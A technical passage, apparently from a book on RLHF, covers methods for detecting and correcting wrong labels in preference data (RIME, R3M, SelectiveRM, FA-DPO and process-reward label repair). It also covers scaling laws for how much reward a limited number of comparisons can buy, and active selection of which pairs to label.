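Suppose 1,000 preference pairs each contain a polite reply and a rude one, the polite reply is always better, and 100 of the labels are wrong. An untrained reward model gives all replies about the same reward, so every label has a loss of about 0.69 and the wrong ones don't stand out. During training, the 900 correct labels push the weights that all pairs share toward rewarding politeness, and the 100 wrong ones push them the other way. These effects balance when the model gives the polite reply a 0.9 probability of winning. A correct label then has a loss of 0.105 and a wrong one a loss of 2.3. To lower the loss further, the model has to memorise details of each wrongly labelled pair, which usually takes longer.

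*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which deep networks learned general patterns first and fitted noisy labels later. *Small-loss selection* uses this delay by treating labels with a low loss as correct and labels with a high loss as suspect. The method depends on timing, because losses carry no information at the start of training, and once a network has memorised its labels, the wrong ones have a low loss too.

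### Trusting, dropping or reversing a preference

RIME applies this idea to simulated robots. Its input is a set of labelled clip pairs, which grows as the policy trains, and the reward model's current prediction for each pair. At every update of the reward model, RIME sorts the labels by their loss:

- It trusts a label whose loss is below a moving lower threshold.
- It reverses a label whose loss is above 6.9, which means that the model gives the recorded winner a probability of less than 1 in 1,000.
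- It leaves out the labels in between, though they can return at a later update.

The lower threshold comes from a short calculation. Let m be the largest loss on any correct label. The model then gives the true winner of each pair a probability of at least exp(−m), so a wrong label's winner gets at most 1 − exp(−m). The loss on a wrong label is therefore at least

−log(1 − exp(−m)) ≈ −log m + m/2.

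If the largest loss among correct labels, m, is 0.105, every wrong label has a loss of at least 2.3. Nobody knows which labels are correct, so in place of m RIME uses the largest loss among the labels it trusted at the previous update. It adds a tolerance to this value because the changing policy produces unfamiliar behaviour, on which even correct labels have a high loss. The tolerance starts at three standard deviations of the losses and shrinks to one as training continues.

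The calculation separates correct from wrong labels only if m is below 0.69. An even comparison has a loss of 0.69 even when the model predicts it perfectly, so the rule suits clear preferences better than close ones. Cheng and colleagues' main tests contained no even comparisons, because their simulated rater always preferred the clip with more reward before the researchers flipped some of its labels.

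If RIME drops correct labels early, the reward model trains on what remains and can become more confident in its mistake, which leads RIME to drop more correct labels. RIME therefore gives the reward model a warm start. Before any labels arrive, the policy explores by earning a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, and the reward model learns to predict that reward. The reward model has then already learned something about the robot's states when the first labels come in. The policy also keeps more of what it learned while exploring, because its reward doesn't change abruptly. But the exploration reward measures novelty rather than success at the task, so the first selections may favour unusual behaviour over good behaviour.

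The table shows results with 30% of labels flipped at random. Walker and Quadruped are walking robots, scored by total true reward. The other two columns give success rates for a robot arm. Cheng and colleagues built RIME on PEBBLE, which does not correct for wrong labels. Adaptive denoising training (ADT) drops the labels with the highest loss, up to 30% of all labels.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
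|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| PEBBLE with ADT | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

ADT achieved most of RIME's gain on two of the four tasks, although ADT's 30% limit happened to equal the true flip rate. On Walker, RIME scored only 457 without the warm start, and the warm start alone scored 483, so neither the warm start nor the rest of RIME helped much without the other. Removing label reversal hurt RIME less on Walker, where it scored 693, than on Button Press, where its success rate fell to 51.4%.

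RIME still needs labels. Halving the number cut its Walker score from 741 to 493 and its Button Press success rate from 80.0% to 38.8%. These 2024 results vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 points on Hammer.

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students who knew nothing about robotics to judge clips of a robot learning to do backflips. The students' choices contradicted an expert's reward formula in nearly 40% of cases, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips from 100 labels and did much better than PEBBLE. As with the Adroit pen task, some of the contradictions may be because the students had a different idea of a good backflip.

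RIME also relies on new labels during training, which makes it hard to use with a fixed dataset. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) presents a method for fixed datasets. It summarises all the preferred clips together and rewards behaviour for resembling that summary, without judging individual labels. Its results stayed stable with up to 20% of labels flipped, while some competing methods lost as much as 73% of their score on some datasets. With 40% flipped, every method performed worse.

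### Votes from several reward models

A single reward model's loss depends partly on chance factors, such as the order of the training examples. Wang and colleagues reduced this effect in early 2024 by averaging over the ten reward models described earlier. They subtracted the rejected response's average reward from the chosen response's and called the difference the preference strength. A negative value suggests a wrong label.

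They then sorted the training pairs by strength, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone. They tested these models on held-out pairs whose labels GPT-4 had cleaned. Training on the two tenths with the lowest strength harmed performance. Training on either of the next two gave an accuracy of about 50%, no better than chance. The remaining pairs were useful, but the tenth with the highest strength was not the best to train on, perhaps because very clear preferences often depend on simple cues.

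Wang and colleagues reverse labels that look wrong and give ambiguous pairs soft labels, which are probabilities between 0 and 1. They also subtract a margin, which depends on preference strength, from the reward difference before calculating the loss. The model then has to separate the two responses by that much more to reach the same loss. They report that these changes made policy training more stable and improved the final responses.

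The comparison with GPT-4 reported earlier suggests where to stop reversing labels. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the lowest strength would raise their agreement with GPT-4 to 83.6%, but reversing those on pairs with a strength near zero would lower it to 45.6%. Reversing every label with a negative strength would therefore change the labels on many pairs where the vote is little better than chance.

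The spread of the ten scores cannot replace their average, because the scores varied most in size at both extremes, when they were strongly in favor of the label and when they were strongly against it.

### An error term for each pair

Keeping or dropping a label is an abrupt choice, and a small change in the threshold can reverse it. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, replace the choice with a number for each pair. Their method, R3M, adds an error term δ to the Bradley–Terry formula, so the probability of the recorded preference is

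1 / (1 + exp(−(reward difference + δ))).

A large δ explains a surprising label without changing any reward. If δ were free, the method could explain every label this way and learn nothing. R3M therefore adds a penalty of λ × |δ| to the loss, which keeps most terms at zero once training has progressed. For a given reward model, the best value is

δ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − reward difference).

With λ = 0.1, the logarithm is 2.2. A pair gets no error term if its recorded winner leads by 3, but δ is 5.2 if the recorded winner trails by 3. Training alternates between updating the reward model and updating the error terms, and it outputs a reward model and a list of pairs with large error terms.

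Whenever δ is positive, the predicted probability of the recorded label is exactly 1 − λ, so the label's weight in the gradient is λ. R3M therefore caps every label's weight at λ. In the example, the label that contradicts the model by 3 has a weight of 0.10 instead of the 0.95 it would have in ordinary training. The label that supports the model by 3 keeps its weight of 0.05, so the contradicting label counts twice as much as the supporting one, instead of 20 times as much.

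Bukharin and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of situations and actions, R3M can recover the rewards about as accurately as training on clean labels if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. The proof doesn't cover a constant flip rate, such as 10%, because the number of wrong labels then grows in proportion to the dataset.

In tests on three simulated robots, R3M beat ordinary training in 26 of 27 combinations of robot, error type and error level, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Both methods did poorly with the most severe errors, for which Bukharin and colleagues reversed the clearest preferences in each batch. At the highest level, which would mean 16 reversals in a batch of 64, R3M reached between 16% and 26% of the score obtained with the true reward, and ordinary training reached between 8% and 21%.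 They also report that a DPO version of R3M beat ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarisation, as judged by another language model.

### Matching labels to predictions

Small-loss selection compares a label with the model's prediction for the same response. SelectiveRM, from Pan and colleagues' 2026 paper on optimal transport, also uses predictions for similar responses.

Optimal transport is like moving heaps of sand into holes. Carrying sand farther takes more effort, and the task is to find the plan that takes the least total effort to empty every heap and fill every hole. Partial optimal transport moves only a set share of the sand and leaves behind the loads that would take the most effort to move.

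SelectiveRM uses a form of optimal transport to match labeled responses to responses carrying the reward model's predicted labels. Each match has a penalty, which is higher if the two responses differ in content, as measured by a frozen language model, or if the label and the prediction disagree. Suppose four of five nearly identical answers are labeled good and one is labeled bad, and the reward model gives each a probability of 0.8 of being good. Within this group, the penalty is 0.22 for matching an answer labeled good and 1.61 for matching the one labeled bad. Ordinary optimal transport has to match all five, so the reward model keeps learning from the "bad" label. If only 80% must match, the plan with the lowest total penalty leaves that label out. The reward model then trains on the matched labels, and the process repeats with its new predictions.

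The designer has to choose the share to match. Pan and colleagues set it to 1 minus the share of labels that Cleanlab flags, and in their tests the best share was close to the true share of correct labels. On HH-RLHF this rule would discard 39% of the labels, though Cleanlab may have flagged many of them because the audit split the pairs.

Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets and measured R² on clean test labels. The table includes versions of their method that each lack one part. Co-teaching is an older form of small-loss selection that uses two networks. ILDE, which softens labels, was the strongest competing method by R².

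| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| Match all labels, using content | 0.259 | 0.413 | 0.710 |
| Leave some labels out, ignoring content | 0.279 | 0.450 | 0.751 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Most of the improvement came from leaving labels out. Also using content added 0.011 to 0.029. SelectiveRM's lead over ILDE was also modest, and ILDE had a lower mean absolute error on HelpSteer.

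The gains partly carried over to a policy. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 20 steps with each reward model and used another model to judge its answers to harmful requests. On HarmBench, the share of safe answers was 72.7% without correction, 74.0% with ILDE and 74.5% with SelectiveRM. On a benchmark of prompts designed to elicit toxic content, it was 21.7% without correction and 26.8% with SelectiveRM.

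Pan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the reward model's true error, but it applies only to responses whose labels SelectiveRM keeps. If SelectiveRM discards most of the labels for some kind of response, the bound offers no assurance about that kind. The bound also assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards. This assumption may fail for mathematical proofs, because the frozen language model may represent two proofs almost identically even when a single minus sign makes one of them invalid.

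### Predicting flips from features of the pair

If some kinds of pairs are mislabeled more often, a model could learn which kinds. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for DPO with a method called FA-DPO, which uses the forward correction described earlier but gives each pair its own flip probability ε. A logistic regression predicts ε from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the policy, and the difference between their rewards. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the regression.

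A label's effect on training depends on ε and on p, the policy's estimated probability that the recorded winner is truly better. The label has its ordinary weight when ε is 0 and no weight when ε is 0.5. Above 0.5, training moves toward the reversed preference, so FA-DPO can drop or reverse a label without a fixed threshold. For example, with ε = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the weight is −0.4, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO.

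However, the same labels can support opposite conclusions. The predicted probability of the recorded label is 0.82 if the policy gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.9 and ε is 0.1, but also if the policy's probability is 0.1 and ε is 0.9. To choose between them, FA-DPO first trains the policy for a while, on the assumption that it will learn the general pattern before it memorises flips, and then fits the regression. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was between 96.8% and 98.6% with this initial training and between 77.0% and 85.0% without it. Xu and colleagues prove that the regression converges quickly, but only if the policy's preference probabilities are already correct.

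### When the cause of the error is known

All of these methods infer that a label is wrong because it disagrees with a pattern. Step labels for process reward models allow a more direct approach. A wrong step can be labeled correct because the policy later corrects its mistake, and that correction is visible in the text.

In January 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed a repair for this case. Their method takes the full text of every rollout from a step. A language model reads each successful rollout and checks whether a later part explicitly corrects the step. If so, the rollout is counted as a failure for that step before the label is calculated as usual. For example, a step with one success in eight rollouts would normally be labeled good, but it is labeled bad if that success depended on correcting the step.

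The reverse error can't be detected this way, because a failed rollout doesn't show whether the earlier step was correct. For these labels, Xie and colleagues again use the model's own confidence. They train a process reward model on the repaired labels. If a label differs from the model's prediction by more than a threshold, they replace it with the prediction. They then train again, and repeat this process several times.

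They tested the two stages on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. The score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. Training on the original labels gave an average score of 30.4. Repairing the labels by reading the rollouts raised it to 44.3, and the repeated training raised it to 57.4. The repair had increased the labels' agreement with human ones by only about three percentage points for the policy that produced them, but it corrected the kind of label that mattered most for finding mistakes. On one set of school mathematics problems, the share of faulty solutions that the model correctly judged rose from 33.2% to 55.6%.

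The practical benefit was smaller when the process reward model chose the best of eight solutions. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 71.5% with the original labels to 75.9% after both stages, while taking the most common of the eight answers gave 75.8%. A competing model trained on 1.5 million samples, compared with 128,000 here, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 76.1% when choosing solutions.

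### Correct labels that look wrong

A high loss shows that a label and a model disagree, and either of them may be wrong. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time, and the reward model is right 95% of the time on familiar topics but only 60% on an unfamiliar one. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows:

| | Familiar topic | Unfamiliar topic |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that contradict the model | 14% | 42% |
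| Share of those labels that are wrong | 68% | 14% |
| Wrong labels after reversing all contradictions | 5% | 40% |
| Wrong labels among those left after dropping all contradictions | 0.6% | 7% |

Reversing every label that contradicts the model replaces those labels with the model's predictions, which helps only where the model is more accurate than the raters. Dropping them instead lowers the share of wrong labels on the unfamiliar topic from 10% to 7%, but every remaining label agrees with the model, so none can correct the 40% of its predictions that are wrong. A single cutoff for the whole dataset tends to remove the most informative labels along with the errors. A designer can reduce this risk by setting a threshold for each topic, or by sending contradicted labels on unfamiliar topics to an expert.

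Filtering can also remove minority views. In the earlier example, three quarters of raters want short answers and one quarter want detailed ones. A reward model that learns this split gives the short answer a probability of 0.75, so the majority's labels have a loss of 0.29 and the minority's 1.39. If a filter drops the minority's labels, the remaining ones are unanimous and the model's prediction moves toward 1. The minority's labels then have an even higher loss at the next update.

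R3M has a milder version of this effect, without dropping any labels. It caps the influence of surprising labels, so with λ = 0.1 and many labels, a 75–25 split becomes a predicted preference of about 97%. This helps if the 25% were mistakes, but is wrong if they reflected a real difference of taste or a close call.

In the earlier example of college admissions advice, 20% of users benefit greatly when the assistant mentions the Pell Grant. If a filter removes their votes, the designer can no longer give them more weight or train a separate reward model for them. The experiments above can't detect this loss because they contain no legitimate minority votes to remove. They treat the original labels, or a programmed reward, as the truth and then flip some labels. As a precaution, the designer can keep the removed labels and check whether they come mainly from a few raters or topics. Shared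 values or specialist knowledge would produce such clusters, whereas random slips should be spread widely.

### Wrong labels that look correct

Errors that follow a feature of the behaviour are harder to find. Suppose the short answer is always better in a certain kind of pair, but raters choose the long one 80% of the time because it looks more thorough. Length is easy for a network to learn, so the wrong labels soon have low loss and the correct 20% have high loss. A method that reverses high-loss labels would then make all the labels wrong. Adding more reward models would not help, because each would learn the same preference for length. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail when errors resemble a genuine pattern.

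The clearest reported case is the study by Li, Kethireddy and Das mentioned earlier, in which a method with no explicit correction often beat a leading noise-robust one. The study used preference-based control tasks, where researchers usually test with randomly flipped labels.

Xu and colleagues found similar evidence for language models. They used a logistic model to score each pair on features such as length, and flipped the label of every pair that scored above 0.8. They adjusted the model until this flipped the chosen share of pairs. As a result, some kinds of pairs were almost always mislabeled and others were almost always labeled correctly. The table shows how often each method ranked clean test pairs correctly after training with 40% of labels flipped this way. Robust DPO is the backward correction with one shared flip rate.

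| Policy and dataset | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Label smoothing | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 47.7% | 53.9% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 56.8% | 60.9% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.7% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 63.1% | 63.2% | 78.5% |

Robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO in three of the four cases, although it had matched training on clean labels in Chowdhury and colleagues' test with 40% random flips. When some kinds of pair always flip and others never do, a shared rate of 40% is far from the truth for nearly every pair. The high variance of backward correction at that rate may also have contributed. Robust DPO beat ordinary DPO on both Pythia datasets at flip rates from 10% to 30%, so the disadvantage was specific to heavy noise. Judging the policies' written responses at 40%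 put robust DPO ahead in two cases and behind in two.

FA-DPO's large lead depends on a favourable test, because a logistic model of the pair's features generated the flips and FA-DPO fits a logistic model to detect them. When Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, the learned flip probabilities still closely followed the real ones. But human errors may depend on features that nobody thought to include.

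FA-DPO also can't represent a simple preference among raters for long answers. Its features are the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference in their lengths, which stay the same whichever response won. It can therefore learn that raters make more mistakes on pairs with very different lengths, but not that they wrongly choose the long answer 40% of the time and the short one only 5% of the time.

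These methods can handle some errors that depend on content. Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with the short-sighted teacher, which gives more weight to the end of a clip. With this teacher's labels, RIME scored 952 on Walker and PEBBLE scored 763. RIME scored 959 with perfect labels. R3M also beat ordinary training in all nine of its tests with short-sighted labels. A clip that ends well is often good throughout, so the teacher's mistakes may have been too few or too varied to form a pattern of their own.

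## How much a limited number of labels can teach, and which labels to collect

A designer who has corrected or filtered the existing labels can still collect more. The scaling law that Aouad and colleagues published in September 2026 describes how much this helps. With M comparisons, the largest gain in true reward that a policy can achieve grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

K is the *KL budget*, a limit on how far the trained policy may move from its starting point, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a system draws N responses from the starting model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. The usual formula for its divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 when N is 8 and 8.0 when N is 8,192.

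### Why the gain grows so slowly

The law comes from the simplified model mentioned earlier, in which each possible response's true reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The designer collects M comparisons, choosing the pairs without knowing their rewards, and the policy then picks a suitable response. The starting policy picks without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ. The gain is the trained policy's average reward minus μ.

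The KL budget limits this gain even if the policy knows every reward. By a standard inequality from information theory, the gain is at most

K/t + tσ²/2

for any positive number t. The sum is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The labels limit the gain even if the policy may move as far as it likes. Since M comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside the 2M they can cover, the policy can't do better than the best suitable response that appeared in a comparison. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. Let Z be the amount by which that response exceeds μ, or zero if none does. The exponential of a maximum is never more than the sum of the exponentials, so the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Together, the two limits give

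gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. The designer picks √(2M) responses, about 775 when M is 300,000, and compares every pair among them. Error-free labels reveal their full ranking. Since the logarithm of a square root is half the original logarithm, the guaranteed gain is lower than the upper bound by a factor of about √2 when M and K are large. Labels with Bradley–Terry noise give nearly the same ranking if M is large enough, because each response is compared with hundreds of others and the noise averages out in its share of wins.

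### What a hundredfold increase buys

The table shows the limit set by the labels when the KL budget is large enough not to matter. Every response suits every prompt when p = 1, while only one response in a hundred suits a given prompt when p = 0.01.

| Comparisons M | Largest gain, p = 1 | Largest gain, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.17σ | 2.87σ |
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 4.17σ |
| 30,000,000 | 5.98σ | 5.16σ |

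Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by 24% if p is 1 and by 45% if p is 0.01. The next hundredfold increase adds 16% or 24%, respectively. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how a large preference dataset was built, estimates that a human-labelled pair costs $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, 3,000 pairs cost $300 to $2,100, and 300,000 pairs cost $30,000 to $210,000.

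The policy also needs a larger KL budget to benefit from the extra labels. A hundredfold increase in M adds 4.6 to log M, so K has to rise by about 4.6. With best-of-N, this means generating about 100 times as many responses to each prompt. Raising K without adding labels risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law by treating the scores of a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward. A smaller language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt. The researchers trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each reward model then chose one of N new responses to each of 128 other prompts, with N ranging up to 8,192. The researchers recorded the highest average true reward each model reached at any N.

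For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak across ten amounts of data, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The evidence for slow growth is strong, but the evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger models when the labels were noise-free. The choice affects forecasts because under log M, every hundredfold increase in comparisons adds the same amount of reward, while under √(log M), going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons adds 17% less than going from 3,000 to 300,000.

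In another run, the researchers drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. The square-root curve still explained 95.1% of the variation for the smallest model, and log M explained 95.4%. So the growth pattern can hold despite many wrong labels if the errors are independent and mostly affect close comparisons. The run included no careless raters, conflicting values or shared biases, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human labels to future work. They also selected or reweighted a fixed model's responses rather than training a policy. They used the true reward to find the best N, so a designer who can't observe it may stop too early or too late and gain less.

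Results on real preference data suggest that the value of additional labels depends on their quality as well as their number. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to its initial dataset barely improved the reward model. With 290,000 curated pairs, a reward model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs in the whole project, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more.

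### Why a near-tie takes so many labels

The number of labels needed to learn which of two responses is better depends on how far apart their rewards are. If the rewards differ by 2.2, a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the better response 90% of the time, and the majority of three such votes is right 97% of the time. If they differ by 0.2, the rater is right only 55% of the time, and it takes about 270 votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time. At 0.02, it takes about 27,000. The number of votes needed grows as one over the square of the difference, and no number of votes can settle an exact tie.

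*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) shows that labelling all pairs equally often can take many more labels than stopping on each pair once its winner is clear. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and a label on one doesn't help with the others. The rewards differ by 1 in 99 of the pairs and by 0.1 in the last. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the last pair needs about 100 labels and each of the others about one. A method that keeps labelling all pairs equally often needs 10,000 labels in total, while one that stops on each pair once its winner is clear needs about 200.

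Many earlier guarantees are worst-case bounds in which the error shrinks as d/√T, where T is the number of labels and d is the number of features that determine the reward. These bounds don't depend on how close the compared responses are in reward. Zhao and Jun's bound does, and it comes close to the minimum number of labels any method needs when the reward differences are not too large. But their criterion is ranking every pair correctly, so a mistake on a near-tie counts as much as any other. A system that returns the worse of two responses loses only the difference between their rewards, so avoiding mistakes on near-ties may not justify 27,000 labels.

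### Rules for choosing pairs

In *active learning*, an algorithm uses the current model to choose which examples to label next. The simplest rule, *uncertainty sampling*, picks the pairs whose predicted preference probability is closest to 0.5.

The prediction can be close to 0.5 for two reasons. The reward model may know little about these responses, in which case a label helps, or it may know them well and correctly predict that raters will split. *Expected information gain*, which papers often call BALD, separates these cases. It requires several reward models that all fit the existing labels, and it looks for pairs on which they disagree. The uncertainty of a prediction p is its entropy,

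H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is one bit at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 or 1. The expected information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. The table applies both rules to four pairs, using two equally plausible reward models.

| Pair | Prediction of model 1 | Prediction of model 2 | Uncertainty (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
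|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known near-tie | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar responses | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Strength in doubt | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Clear preference | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling gives the near-tie the same score as the unfamiliar pair, and would select it for labeling before the pair whose strength of preference is in doubt. Expected information gain would not select the near-tie at all, but it can't find a mistake that all the reward models share.

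Other rules try to cover the *feature space*, the range of ways in which two responses can differ. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply one called D-optimal design to the numbers that a reward model computes just before its final layer. Let x be the difference between the two responses' numbers, and p the predicted preference. The rule picks a batch of pairs that maximises the determinant of

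Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ.

With two features, politeness and accuracy, suppose every pair differs only in politeness. The labels then can't show how much accuracy matters, so the determinant is zero. Adding a pair that differs in accuracy makes the determinant positive.

The formula also explains why Shen and colleagues recommend pairs with moderate reward differences. If a single feature determines the reward, the information in a label is proportional to Δ²p(1 − p), where Δ is the reward difference and p is the probability that a rater prefers the higher-reward response. This is largest at Δ = 2.4, where p is about 92%. It is 44 times smaller at Δ = 0.2, because the responses barely differ, and five times smaller at Δ = 6, because the rater's choice is nearly certain.

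Labels on a near-tie are more useful when the two answers differ in several features. If a polite but vague answer nearly ties with a rude but precise one, labels on that pair show how raters trade politeness against precision, which affects many other comparisons. Labels on a near-tie between two almost identical answers provide very little information. Uncertainty sampling treats both pairs alike, whereas D-optimal design favours the one with the larger difference in features.

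Zhao and Jun combine two of these ideas in one rule. For each pair, they subtract the size of the estimated reward difference from its margin of error, and they label the pair with the largest result. If one estimate is 3 ± 2 and another is 0.2 ± 0.5, the results are −1 and 0.3. The rule picks the second pair, despite its smaller margin of error, because it is still unclear which option in that pair is better. As more labels reduce a pair's margin of error, the rule moves on to other pairs, but it can keep picking a near-tie for a long time.

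An algorithm can choose the annotator as well as the comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that select both together, which is useful when some annotators know more about a topic than others.

### Tests against random selection

Choosing examples to label at random takes almost no computation and covers the data evenly, so any other selection rule has to do enough better to justify its extra computation.

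Some rules for choosing which comparisons to label do help when training reward models. Shen and colleagues compared eight rules on two datasets with three language models and found that two classical experimental designs performed best and most consistently. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made labelling even more efficient. Zhao and Jun tested their own simple rule on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, training only the last layer of a reward model and adding 50 labels at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately with their rule than with random selection or four other rules. D-optimal design did well early but then fell behind, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up.

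In a simulation, Zhao and Jun found a case where uncertainty sampling did much worse than random selection. They made 40 of 100 pairs near-ties, and the two options differed in much the same way in all 40. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on those pairs, and the model's predictions remained uncertain for many of the 60 clear ones.

Whether active selection helps also depends on how a method estimates uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active and random selection for five methods. Active selection clearly helped three of them, including an ensemble of separately trained networks. It did not help the paper's own method or one that estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network.

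Training a policy on the labels may require different pairs than training a reward model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected candidate responses from 30 language models and compared rules for choosing one pair per prompt. A large language model labeled the chosen pairs. On each rule's labels, they trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on one benchmark for the reward model. They treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

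| Selection rule | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two probably good responses (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Large predicted gap, sampled (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large and a small model, no labels (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large predicted gaps outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. The last row suggests that informative labels weren't the main reason. DeltaQwen produced the best policy without collecting any labels, because it assumes that the larger model's response is better. DPO appears to benefit from training on a good response paired with a bad one, even when the label is predictable. A reward model also has to learn about comparisons whose outcome isn't obvious,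 and DeltaQwen did far worse than random selection for training reward models.

These results conflict with *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), which found that pairs with small predicted differences are the best for training and that more of the labels should go to early rounds. Both studies used models as raters. The 2024 paper also counted every label as equally expensive, although close comparisons probably take people longer. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, annotators took between 10 seconds and five minutes per pair.

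Even large predicted gaps may not help when all the candidates come from one policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection on four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The models were trained with online DPO, in which the current policy writes the responses to be compared. The active method first picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. It did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and it took about 20 times as long per round. Oh and colleagues suggest that the policy's own responses are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. The 30 models in *ActiveUltraFeedback* also offered a wider range of quality to choose from.

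The active method did make training more stable for one weaker model, Gemma-2B. With random selection, some runs collapsed, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 points under one judge and 12 under another. With active selection, accuracy changed by less than half a point. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, so their result doesn't rule out gains from other active methods.

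*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction in labels. Its algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 to match ordinary training on 200,000. The algorithm updates the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons, and uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. Ordinary training used only responses from the starting policy. The tenfold reduction therefore combines the effects of frequent updates, a more stable training rule and better selection. Frequent updates may help because each new label then concerns better responses than the last, whereas Aouad and colleagues' comparisons all came from one fixed model. Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels would match a billion under ordinary training, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. In all their experiments,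 a reward model supplied the labels in place of human raters.

### One label each on many pairs, or several on few

For random errors, the earlier choice between labelling 3,000 pairs once and 1,000 pairs three times comes down to a short calculation. With a flip rate of ε = 0.3, the majority of three votes is wrong with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 0.216.

The correction of the training loss showed that the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so a noisy label is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a clean one. A single label is worth 0.16 of a clean label. A majority vote of three labels is worth (1 − 0.432)² = 0.32, or 0.11 per label. The 3,000 single labels are therefore worth 480 clean ones, and the 1,000 votes are worth 323.

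By this measure, taking a majority vote of three labels on one pair is never worth more than labelling three new pairs once each, whatever the flip rate. At ε = 0.1, a single label is worth 0.64 and each label in a vote is worth 0.30. As ε approaches one half, each label in a vote is worth three quarters of a single label. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reached a similar conclusion with theory and experiments, but only for workers whose quality is above a threshold. The measure has no threshold because it assumes that training averages errors across pairs. A large network may instead memorise single labels, and then repeated labels can be worth more than this measure indicates.

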